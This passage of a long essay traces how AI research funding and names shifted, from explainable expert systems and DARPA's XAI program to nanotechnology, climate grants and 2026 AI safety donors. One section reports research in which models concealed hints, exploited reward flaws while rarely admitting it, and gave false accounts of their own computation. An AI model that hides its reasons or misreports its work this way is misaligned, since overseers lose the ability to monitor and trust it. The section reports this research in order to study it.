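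Explainable Expert Systems depended more heavily on DARPA. The agency was sponsoring the project by 1985, according to the Information Sciences Institute's *1985 Annual Technical Report* (1986). *Explanations in knowledge systems*, by Swartout, Paris and Moore, describes it as part of Strategic Computing. DARPA was still funding it in 1991, through an agreement with NASA's Ames Research Center, so the project had survived Jack Schwartz's cuts to expert systems without dropping "expert systems" from its name.

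The project's funding probably ended in 1993 or soon afterward. Strategic Computing closed in June 1993, and NASA gave the project's final report, Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems*, an archive number from its 1994 series. These dates don't show whether DARPA refused to continue or the researchers had stopped asking. But it is hard to blame the project's name, since it stayed the same while DARPA's interest in expert systems rose and fell.

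There is better evidence from medical AI that researchers avoided unpopular names. Shortliffe recalls that at the time of a European conference in 1991, researchers in the field were active but reluctant to call their work AI or expert systems research. He writes that funding fell for anything explicitly related to AI, and that people chose new terms. Specialists in representing knowledge, for example, turned to "ontologies", formal descriptions of a subject's concepts and the relations between them.

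Shortliffe was there, so he is a stronger witness than most people who have made this claim. But he doesn't name a grant that survived because of a new term, and in 1991 he told colleagues that excellent work was still getting support despite AI's disfavor. "Ontology" also had technical content. Ontologies make statements such as "*E. coli* is a bacterium", and Clancey had asked for such statements in 1983, before the downturn.

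The people who worked on explanation moved into several fields. Johanna Moore joined a center for research on learning at the University of Pittsburgh and later moved to Edinburgh, continuing to work on dialogue and tutoring. Cécile Paris moved to Australia and worked on generating text suited to particular readers. Clancey joined an institute that studied how people learn and work, and then NASA. In these fields they could study how a person understands an explanation without having to sell an expert system first.

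### Nothing left to replay

Explainable Expert Systems required knowledge that people had written down, but the successful programs of the 1990s increasingly learned from data, and more money would not have solved that problem. IBM's speech program could have printed the probabilities that made it choose "hear" over "here". The printout would have been a completely faithful record of how the program chose, but it would not have included any reason involving judges or courts.

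A neural network's decisions are even harder to explain. Suppose a small network decides whether to approve a loan using 20 facts about the applicant, a layer of 50 units and one output. It has 1,050 weights, not counting the units' adjustable thresholds. We could print every multiplication that led to a refusal, but a weight of 0.37 between the applicant's income and the twelfth unit doesn't mean anything by itself, and training could produce a different set of weights that makes almost the same decisions. Senator wrote in 2026 that people find it difficult, if not impossible, to examine the knowledge stored in a large language model's weights.

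Explanation also mattered less where people could easily see whether the output was right, as with check-reading machines. Shortliffe similarly says that cardiologists accept a computer's reading of an electrocardiogram because they can check the trace themselves. He thinks this does not extend to programs that advise doctors directly on diagnosis or treatment, and he calls "black boxes" unacceptable there.

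The end of DARPA's support broke up a team that knew how to explain rule-based programs. At about the same time, the field changed methods, so even an intact team would have had to start again on the programs people were now using.

### "Explainable AI"

In 2004, Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso used the name "explainable artificial intelligence" for part of an army training game that let officers question simulated soldiers after a mission about what they had done. Van Lent worked at another institute of the University of Southern California, and Swartout, from the old project, was by then that institute's director of technology. The game's soldiers followed explicit instructions, which made their behavior much easier to explain than a neural network's.

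DARPA announced its Explainable AI program in 2016, when neural networks had become the leading method and the military was considering how to use them. The program was meant to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues write in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that the agency formulated it in 2015, began the research in 2017 and ended it in 2021. DARPA had already used the word "explainable" about thirty years earlier, when it funded "Explainable Expert Systems", but the new program dealt with different systems and most of its technical work was different.

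Many of the new methods explained one decision at a time. A heat map colors the parts of an image that most affected the answer. Another method changes the input slightly many times, records how the answer changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. For a loan application, the formula might show that debt counted heavily against this applicant. The formula describes how the network behaves for similar applications, but the network does not use it.

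This brought back the problem Moore and Paris had called fidelity. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of heat map by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. A map that showed what the network had learned should have changed completely. Some of the maps hardly changed, so they mostly reflected the image. People had found them convincing because they outlined the objects a person would look at.

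The DARPA program drew on the earlier work. In 2019, Shane Mueller, Robert Hoffman and colleagues, including Clancey, wrote a long review of explanation for the program, covering expert systems, tutoring programs and psychology. They urged AI researchers to report their experiments the way psychologists do, with details of the participants, tasks and comparison groups. Swartout's informal trials would have fallen short of that standard, and so did many newer studies. BBVA OpenMind's *Explainable AI Systems* also cites 1993 research on expert systems to support DARPA's case, and notes that novices and experts use explanations differently.

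The older research was most useful for deciding what to ask of an explanation. It had shown that an accurate trace may leave out the reasons, that different users need different answers, and that an explanation can satisfy people without being true. Its software was much less useful because it depended on written rules and principles. Moore and Paris had put fidelity at the top of their list in 1991, but the developers of heat maps had to rediscover its importance by testing their own methods.

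### Does a model's stated reasoning match its computation?

Large language models can write out their reasoning in English before they answer, and explain an answer afterward if a user asks. This resembles Mycin's WHY command, but Mycin took its explanations from a record of the rules it had applied. A language model generates its explanation with the same network that produced the answer, and the explanation may leave out information that the network used.

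The reasoning a model writes before its answer has some connection to that answer, because the model's earlier words are part of its input as it continues. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much this reasoning leaves out by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning gave an argument for the answer without mentioning the hint.

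In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a model could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw. The models learned to do this in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. This result is more worrying for safety than the one about hints, because catching a model that cheats is a main reason for reading its reasoning.

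Explanations given after the answer can be wrong in a different way. Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of the computation that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. The physicians Clancey questioned had a similar difficulty, but the model gave its incorrect account fluently, so a user would have had less reason to doubt it.

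Written reasoning seems more reliable when a model can't do the task without it. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need to record intermediate results during a long calculation. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested harder tasks of this kind in 2025 and found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning. The text is therefore useful evidence of complicated plans, even though it often leaves out simpler influences.

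Training can weaken that evidence. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. All these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so the percentages may differ for the models of late 2026. Developers can repeat the hint test on each new model, since it requires only the model's answers and its written reasoning. Tracing the computation, as Lindsey's group did, requires access to the weights and much more work.

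## Did the new names decide what survived?

New names probably decided very little by themselves. They may have protected some projects from officials who disliked a label, but sponsors and useful results explain more of what survived. There are four main explanations for why renaming and survival so often went together:

- New names gave cover to work that did not change.
- New names attracted new sponsors, whose purposes then changed the work.
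- Good results and cheaper computers decided which work continued, and the names followed.
- People remember renamed projects that succeeded and forget those that failed, so the pattern is partly an illusion.

More than one of these can be true, even of the same project.

### Cover for unchanged work

Some of the best evidence that a name can protect research comes from climate science. In March 2025, managers at the US Department of Agriculture's research service told staff to avoid more than 100 words and phrases in agreements and contracts, about a third of which concerned climate change. Staff switched to terms such as "extreme weather" and "soil health". *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026), a Grist analysis reprinted by Government Executive, found a similar change at the NSF. The number of NSF grants that mentioned "climate change"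 in their titles or abstracts fell 83 percent, from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, while mentions of "extreme weather" rose.

Trent Ford, the state climatologist of Illinois, said that grants "obviously studying the impacts of climate change" got through if they avoided the term "climate change". In late 2024, his team sent the NSF a proposal with a line about talking to a diverse group of farmers. By the time the agency reviewed it, the administration had changed. The NSF liked the proposal but asked the team to remove the line and confirm that they would talk to "all American farmers". It approved the new version in April 2025. The team, the agency and nearly all of the research stayed the same, so this is close to a direct test of wording.

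A label can also end a project. An anonymous scientist at the Department of Agriculture said the government had eliminated every project with "CC", for climate change, in front of its name. One was a project to grow plants without soil, which had little to do with the climate and had been labeled "CC" to please the previous administration.

These cases show that using a new name as cover can work, but the NSF figures don't show how often it did. The agency's staff also approved fewer climate projects, and Grist doesn't estimate how many of the missing grants continued under other names. Researchers may also change more than the wording. Scientific American's *If you study prostitutes, would you tell the NIH?* reports that after a 2003 political controversy over research funded by the National Institutes of Health, some scientists told the sociologist Joanna Kempner that they were more likely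 to add work on sexual abstinence to their proposals. They saw little scientific value in it but thought funders would like it.

Cover worked in Ford's case because critics objected to particular words, while the people who understood the research still wanted to fund it. AI researchers were rarely in that position. Craig Fields came closest when he kept quiet about Strategic Computing before Congress and saved much of its funding. But a new title would not have won over Jack Schwartz at DARPA, who objected to the rule-based method itself.

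### Names that attract sponsors

Nanotechnology is the best-studied example of a name that attracted money. In 2000 the US government announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative to support research on matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometers, or billionths of a meter. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) describes "nanotechnology" as an umbrella term, a label that covers many kinds of research and connects them to something policymakers want. In 1999 the chemist Richard Smalley told a congressional committee that the field needed someone bold enough to "put a flag in the ground", almost the same image McCarthy had used for his choice of "artificial intelligence".

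Research institutes added "nanotechnology" to their names. Publishers had launched 18 journals on the subject by 1998 and 165 by 2010. In Slate (2016), an insider quoted a colleague who called the word "a 14-letter fast-track to funding". Eric Drexler, who had popularized the term, complained in *Nano a gigantic label* (2003) that people were applying it to work scientists had been doing for decades.

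Drexler had used "nanotechnology" for a plan to build things with molecular machines, but once the word attracted government money, mainstream researchers dismissed his plan as science fiction. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn had called this kind of behavior "boundary-work" in 1983, arguing that scientists define the limits of science differently depending on whether they are seeking authority, money or freedom from interference. AI researchers did something similar when they left neural networks out of their textbooks, though people now mostly use "artificial intelligence" to mean neural networks.

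In a study of nanotechnology in the United States, Granqvist and Laurila found that scientists who drew on ideas already familiar to the public made their field more vulnerable to outside intervention.

Whether a company carried the nanotechnology label was a poor guide to its work. In *Hedging your bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley cite Woolley's finding that only 298 of the 1,682 firms listed in five nanotechnology directories, or 18 percent, had nanotechnology capabilities. The other 1,384 lacked them, though directory editors may have listed some that never asked for the label. The researchers also found executives who avoided the label even though their firms had the technology, and many who used it on some occasions and rejected it on others. These firms were looking for investors and customers, and university researchers may have behaved differently.

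### Did the sponsors change the work?

Jung and Lee (2013), in *The impacts of science and technology policy interventions on university research*, examined nanotechnology patents filed between 1996 and 2007 using difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same period. Suppose that the share of patents with a broad scope fell from 40 to 30 percent at American universities after 2000, but only from 40 to 38 percent at other institutions. The method would attribute 8 of the 10 points to the American initiative, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

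Using patent data, Jung and Lee found that American universities drew more on industry knowledge after the initiative began. The universities also branched out less into new technologies, narrowed their research and became less likely to produce breakthroughs. Patents record only part of what a university does, so basic research may have changed less.

Pressure from sponsors may come late. Rip and Voß write that nanotechnology funding at first let scientists pursue their own interests, and that policymakers began to press for useful results in the late 2000s. In the Netherlands, a program that ran from 2003 to 2010 presented its research as basic science with some possible applications. Its successor had to justify much of its work in terms of energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed it to spend 15 percent of its budget on studying possible risks.

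Researchers do not necessarily keep the interests they adopt for a sponsor. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience. Some had won thematic grants, for which the agency proposed the aims, and others had proposed their own aims. The study worked like this:

1. Madsen and Nielsen matched recipients of thematic grants with similar researchers who had chosen their own aims.
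2. They sorted publications into topics according to which papers cited each other, so the result did not depend on the words in a title.
3. They measured how similar each researcher's mix of topics was before, during and after the grant.

Researchers with thematic grants changed topics more than their matched peers, but both groups tended to return to their original interests when the funding ended.

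*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a Research on Research Institute (RoRI) study of Norwegian and Swiss grants, found even less steering. It reports no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger changes of topic than open ones. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' other papers changed much less. A researcher may therefore satisfy a sponsor with a few papers and carry on with the rest of their work.

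These studies suggest that short grants have limited effects on established researchers. AI's sponsors often funded work for longer and also paid for students, who had no earlier research to return to. Such support, including the security agencies' long backing of program verification, probably had a more lasting effect than the grants in these studies, but nobody has measured it.

### Useful products and cheaper computers

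Relational databases, which store information in tables, are a good comparison for expert systems. A company can use one to find every customer in Ohio who owes more than $1,000 without writing a program to search for them. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* points out that both technologies began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, led to impressive prototypes, and reached the market through startups with close ties to universities. IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, did the crucial early work on relational databases.

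Database companies such as Oracle then thrived, while most businesses struggled to develop the skills to use expert systems. Databases were useful to more customers. Renaming can't explain the difference, since databases kept their name. Nor can a general loss of interest in ambitious software, because companies were buying both products at about the same time. However, databases had never been part of AI, so the comparison doesn't show whether the AI label hurt expert systems that worked well.

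Speech recognition and neural networks also found customers once computers were cheap enough, and those customers could judge the results for themselves. A name may affect the first sale in such cases, but it matters less once people have used the product.

This explanation works less well for the years before a product exists. Later results can show who was right to wait, but the research needs funding in the meantime. IBM funded speech recognition in the 1970s and a Canadian research institute funded neural networks around 2000, each for its own reasons, when neither technology had produced much that could be sold.

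### Research that kept its name

Doug Lenat's Cyc project survived without a new name or a clear success. Lenat wanted to give a program the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of it would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. An industrial consortium, formed to counter Japanese competition, paid for the work.

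Cyc never fulfilled that vision, partly because building one consistent store of knowledge proved impossible. When the consortium began to break up in 1994, a private company took over the project. The project's aim stayed the same because the company existed to pursue it. Thirty years later the company was still developing and licensing Cyc, which had grown to 30 million rules.

AI research in South Korea grew under the name "artificial intelligence" while the field was shrinking in the United States. *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea* (Shin, 2018) describes researchers who returned from American universities in 1985 and founded the Artificial Intelligence Research Association. Its chairman, Kim Jin-Hyung, knew about the American disappointments of the 1970s. In the association's newsletter in 1986, he complained that most news reports exaggerated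 a few successes.

The group chose a local problem, getting computers to read handwritten Korean. The Korean alphabet, Hangul, combines 14 consonants and 10 vowels into characters that often look very similar. Several researchers turned to neural networks, which they hoped would recognize characters as the brain does. Government and industry supported the work. The military regime wanted advanced technology to help legitimize its rule, while the democracy movement wanted computers that ordinary Koreans could use without learning English. In 1994 the Korean researchers hosted a conference on neural networks with 300 papers from 20 countries.

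South Korea shows that the words "artificial intelligence" did not put off sponsors everywhere. It also suggests that steady results weren't essential, since some of the new methods disappointed, which researchers blamed on the hardware. But the evidence for growth is rough, because Shin counts publications with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence", and some of the increase may come from medicine. She also gives no yearly budgets.

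University courses are another exception. In 1968 the main American computing society included AI in its model curriculum as an advanced elective, one of 22 courses. By 1988 a task force had named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas of computer science. The 1991 curriculum gave the subject nine lecture hours, as many as databases. Universities didn't always follow these recommendations, but we would expect the opposite trend if the name had become unusable. Teaching depended more on student demand than on grant reviewers, and the number of American computer science degrees rose from 2,388 to 15,121 in the ten years to 1981.

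### Forgotten failures

Suppose that 100 AI projects lost their funding in 1988. Forty took new names, sixty kept their old ones, and a quarter of each group survived until 2000, leaving ten survivors with new names and fifteen with old ones. A historian writing a book about renaming would look for the ten, whose founders might remember that things improved soon after they changed the name. Few people would think to interview the leaders of the thirty renamed projects that closed, so every case in the book would be a success, even though renaming had made no difference.

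Some failed projects are known only by chance. In *The Coming AI Tsunami*, a panel transcript introduced by Handby, Chris Reynolds describes CODIL, a computer language he began designing in the 1960s for a "human-friendly electronic clerk" that could always explain what it was doing. An early simulation worked, but his employer became part of a larger company, which closed his research division. He took the project to Brunel University, where it got favorable reviews, but a new head of department told him it must be wrong because it did not fit conventional AI. He left during a family crisis. The project's papers filled one side of his garage, and he returned to them only after his son said that clearing them out would take a dumpster.

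CODIL was a forgotten failure, though renaming had little to do with it. Artificial life is a better example of a new name that did not last. Christopher Langton coined the term for the study of lifelike processes in computers, and the Santa Fe Institute promoted it. *Between the Booms* notes that a 1996 textbook treated the field as one of three main approaches to AI, alongside symbols and neural networks. Despite its exciting name and prominent sponsor, it did not become a lasting discipline. Some of the work on simulating biology continued as "systems biology".

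People also forget the names that lost. "Nanotechnology" was one of several competing labels for recasting materials science in the US Department of Energy during the 1990s, according to *The ennobling unity of science and technology*. If another label had won, people might now credit it with bringing in the money.

Research can also get a new name after it succeeds. On the same panel as Reynolds, the sociologist Vassilis Galanos described the "AI effect": "Every time AI achieves something, it's not considered to be AI anymore." The work moves to its own journals and conferences, so someone looking back finds useful technology under a new name and may assume that the name came before the success. Business rules probably fit this description, because companies were already using coded rules when vendors began to sell them under that label.

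### The cases side by side

| Case | New name | New sponsor | Measured progress | Change of content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational linguistics | Yes, before the 1966 cut | Sought, mainly the NSF | Little at first | Toward basic research | Survived, but money came slowly |
| British AI as IKBS | Yes | Alvey Programme | Few products | Some | Grew, then lost funding |
| DARPA's parallel computers | Yes, "high-performance computing" | More federal agencies | Some | From AI to numerical work | Continued |
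| Business rules | Yes | Ordinary software buyers | Savings at some firms | Little | Still in use |
| Speech recognition | No | IBM, then DARPA again | Yes, word errors | From rules to statistics | Became a product |
| Neural networks | Later, "deep learning" | Canadian institute, then companies | Yes, shared tests | New training methods | Became the leading approach |
| Program verification | No | Security agencies, then chip makers | Yes, checked proofs | From secrecy to correct circuits | In regular use |
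| Explainable Expert Systems | No | None after DARPA | Little | Ended before the methods changed | Team dispersed |
| Cyc | No | Private company | Growth in rules | Little | Continued |
| AI in South Korea | No | Government and industry | Mixed | Toward neural networks | Grew |
| University AI courses | No | No | Does not apply | Gradual | Grew |
| Relational databases | No | Commercial customers | Yes, sales | From prototypes to products | Became standard |

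Work continued for at least some years in all five cases with a new name and in six of the seven without one, so a new name was not necessary. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so we can't use the proportions to estimate how much renaming helped.

Intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS) offer some support for the idea that new names helped AI research survive by disguising it, but fear of Japanese competition better explains the funding. DARPA's work on parallel computers is consistent with both disguise and a change of purpose. Computational linguistics is evidence against the disguise explanation, because the new name brought in little money.

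Program verification shows most clearly how sponsors reshape research, because its aims changed when its sponsors did, while its name hardly changed. South Korea also fits the view that sponsors matter most, although sponsors there did not require a new name. The end of Explainable Expert Systems fits this view only partly, because the field was changing methods at the same time.

Speech recognition, neural networks and relational databases are the best evidence that research survived because it produced useful results. On Handby's panel, Galanos gave a different account of neural networks, suggesting that Hinton had rebranded his work because people did not regard it as AI. But the Dartmouth proposal had used "neuron nets" in 1955, so Hinton's name for his field was older than his career. The name "deep learning" was newer, and it arrived with better training methods.

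Cyc fits none of the four explanations well. University courses mainly show that the pressure to rename depended on who was paying. The best explanation for the other cases is that a sponsor kept the work going until it was useful, and then customers wanted it. Names mattered most when someone far from the research made decisions based on them.

### Records that would separate the explanations

Grant records could provide a much better test than memoirs. A researcher could list everyone who applied to the NSF for AI funding in 1985 and follow all their proposals for ten years, including the rejected ones. The researcher would record each proposal's title and content separately.

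Content is harder to classify, but researchers can use citations, as Madsen and Nielsen did, or search for technical terms, as Wang, Porter and colleagues (2019) did in *Updating a Search Strategy to Track Emerging Nanotechnologies*. Their search of a database of scientific papers returned about 2.3 million records before they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers. Only about 1.5 million contained a word beginning with "nano". The search found the other third through terms such as "graphene" and "quantum dot", or through specialist journals. A similar search for "production rule" and "inference engine" could find expert systems in proposals that called them decision aids.

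The explanations predict different results:

- **Cover:** among proposals with the same content, sent to the same agency in the same year, those without "AI" in the title would win more often.
- **New sponsors:** content would change after researchers moved to a new funder, whether or not they changed the title.
- **Results:** funding would follow test scores or sales, and new names would tend to appear after the improvement.
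- **Forgotten failures:** renamed projects would close about as often as similar projects that kept their names.

Rejected proposals are essential for testing whether the new names gave research cover, but agencies generally keep them confidential. For DARPA, internal memoranda might matter more than the proposals.

Nanotechnology is only a mild test of what happens when money for a name declines, because its American budget request for 2019 was still $1.4 billion, only 5 percent below the previous year's estimate. The physicist Richard Jones's first reaction to the question, in Soft Machines' *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, was that nothing would change, because scientists would relabel their work again. Wang and colleagues found that publications continued to grow strongly worldwide, though more slowly in the United States, where funding was falling.

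Climate research would be an easier place to start. The titles and abstracts of funded NSF grants are public, and many of the researchers who won the 889 grants of 2023 are still applying. A study could check which of them won funding again by 2027, and whether those who dropped the term "climate change" were still working on the subject.

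## Who pays for alignment research, and is it already being renamed?

Philanthropists expect to give AI safety roughly $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. Over half should come from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Government institutes have much smaller budgets, and AI companies don't report what they spend on their alignment teams. The British and American governments have both dropped "safety" from the names of the institutes that test AI models. They did so for political reasons during an investment boom, whereas the founders of IKBS chose that name to help AI recover from a funding cut.

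Nearly all the available figures cover "AI safety", which includes policy, computer security and training courses for newcomers as well as alignment research.

### Donors

The fullest list of donors is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website for small grants and last updated the bulletin on November 1. It used published grants where it could and funders' stated plans elsewhere. These are its figures in millions of dollars:

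| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | A staff member's post |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from grants it was finalizing in June and its wider plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target in recruitment material, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A maximum for all its subjects |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | 100 | A job advertisement |
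| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommendations from its main round |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 | Mixed |

The total is about $566 million for 2025 and $1,852 million for 2026. The 2026 figure is less certain because much of it is a forecast and some money is counted twice. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna is the main donor behind Coefficient, is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, is providing the other $34 million. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders. The field therefore has fewer independent donors than the table suggests.

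Sources differ even on how much Coefficient gave in 2025. Manifund reached $409 million by adding two public lists of grants, $324 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field, up from $168 million in 2024, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than its own figure for all of 2025.

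Grantees will spend many of these commitments over several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three years, mostly to collect data on AI progress, which few people would call alignment research. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute.

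Manifund estimates that the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff handle all this money, 75 of them at Coefficient Giving. That 75 includes the 43 people on Coefficient's AI teams and a share of its support staff. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its growth. Doug Lenat similarly worried in 1978 that AI was shorter of competent researchers than of money.

### Company teams

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ alignment researchers, but they do not publish separate budgets for them. Such a budget would be hard to define because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is both doing safety work and finishing a product. The sums are probably large. If a company had 100 alignment researchers who each cost $1 million a year, it would spend $100 million a year before buying computing time.

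Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked in technical AI safety research and 500 in other AI safety jobs. McAleese listed organizations and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. He included company teams but had to estimate their size from outside, and funding has roughly tripled since then.

A company's commitment to alignment research can also change. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. It dissolved the team the following May, after both of the team's leaders left. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

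Some companies support research outside their own labs. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million that the AI Security Institute set up. Leading AI companies also started a fund of just over $10 million in 2023 through their Frontier Model Forum, but it appears to be winding down. Although AI companies have more money than ever, the fund has announced no new grantees in 2026.

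### Government institutes

Britain's institute is the best funded of the government bodies discussed here. DSIT (2025), the department that runs it, allotted it £66 million for 2025–26 and then £60 million a year until 2030 to maintain its current operations. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, equal to two years of the planned budget.

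The American center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth as much. According to *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, the amount was the same in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If so, the 2025 renaming did not change the center's regular budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the center's 2026 resources at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. It estimates that even a limited version of the center would need $26 million a year.

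The center may get more money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). NIST, the standards agency that houses it, has since planned to increase the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Congress would have to approve the increase, and a House bill would give NIST's laboratories much less than they had in 2026.

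DARPA has also returned as a funder. With the National Science Foundation, it runs AI Forge, which offers American universities one-year grants of about $1.5 million. The program covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, robustness and assurance. Others call much of this alignment research, though neither "alignment" nor "safety" appears in the program's title.

### How much depends on the price of AI shares?

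Most of the private money depends on technology shares, and a growing part depends on AI companies. Moskovitz made his fortune cofounding Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now spends heavily on AI. He and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic, and in 2025 they reportedly moved a stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its OpenAI stake, which was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in October 2025.

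Coefficient Giving has been looking for other donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation). That is about a fifth of its giving across all causes. But some of the most likely new donors own shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's cofounders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match.

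Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press reported that it sold shares at $83 each and that the price rose 17 percent on the first day. Suppose an employee has pledged 100,000 shares to a research group:

| Date | Value of the gift |
|---|---|
| Offering price | $8.3 million |
| End of the first day | About $9.7 million |
| Within the first week | Less than $8.3 million at one point |
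| December 4 | About $12 million |

The last two rows use prices reported by Fortune. A research group could hire several more people at the December price than at the lowest one, but it would be unwise to promise them permanent jobs. Employees also usually have to wait some months after a company goes public before they can sell their shares. Coefficient Giving is planning for a possible wave of new donations but says it doesn't know how large it will be or when it will come.

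Company teams are exposed as well. OpenAI still spends more than it earns, so investors in effect pay part of its researchers' salaries.

Some funders have rules about AI money, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest. Astralis refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it normally gives the shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Neither rule would protect a funder if its remaining donors lost money in a fall in technology shares. The British institute is less exposed to the stock market because its budget comes from taxes, though DSIT calls its figures a guide and says it may move money between programs.

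### The FTX collapse

AI safety has lost a large donor once before. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded a charity called the Future Fund. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes. FTX went bankrupt in November.

A few weeks later, the New York Times found that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had put more than $530 million in grants and investments into work on the dangers of AI, spread over more than 70 companies, laboratories and individuals. About $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic, so the other recipients combined had been promised roughly $30 million.

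Anthropic had already received FTX's investment and kept it. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion. But the Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, 2022, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments to grantees. There seems to be no complete public list of the AI safety grants that went unpaid, but the loss must have been smaller than $30 million, because some recipients had already been paid.

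Even those recipients might have had to give the money back, since a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes recover its recent gifts. The Alignment Research Center decided to return its $1.25 million. FTX's lawyers later investigated $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had received.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered its faster grants to people who couldn't wait. Open Philanthropy also gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million that November, but it paused most other new commitments on AI and related risks while it reassessed its plans. Its donors had also become poorer, because Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022.

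One project that clearly ended was a Future Fund contest with prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed the fund's views on AI. Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023, with $225,000 in total prizes. We know much less about people who were about to start a project but took another job, so accounts of this episode overrepresent the survivors, as accounts of the AI winters do.

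The shock was small by current standards, since the $30 million in grants would be less than 2 percent of what donors expect to give in 2026. It also hit only one major donor directly, and interest in AI surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month. The episode is better evidence of how quickly a commitment can vanish than of how the field would cope with a long shortage.

### Funders that renamed themselves

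Several funders have renamed themselves or their programs. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving to reflect its growing number of donors. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, and the charity that ran it opened a Transformative AI Fund in its place, with new management and about $0.9 million of the old fund's money. The outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. The new fund pays for much the same kinds of research.

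Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, now runs its "AI Safety Science" work as "Science of Trustworthy AI". In 2026 it was still inviting proposals on interpretability and multi-agent safety under the new name. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" program covers model safety as well as defenses against biological and computer attacks and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation has not published a list of grants, so outsiders can't tell how much of its expected $250 million is for alignment research.

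None of these funders was responding to a shortage of money for AI. Researchers applying to them may still choose words that match the new titles, much as applicants to Eamon Barrett at the NSF could have done in 1978.

### Britain: from "safety" to "security"

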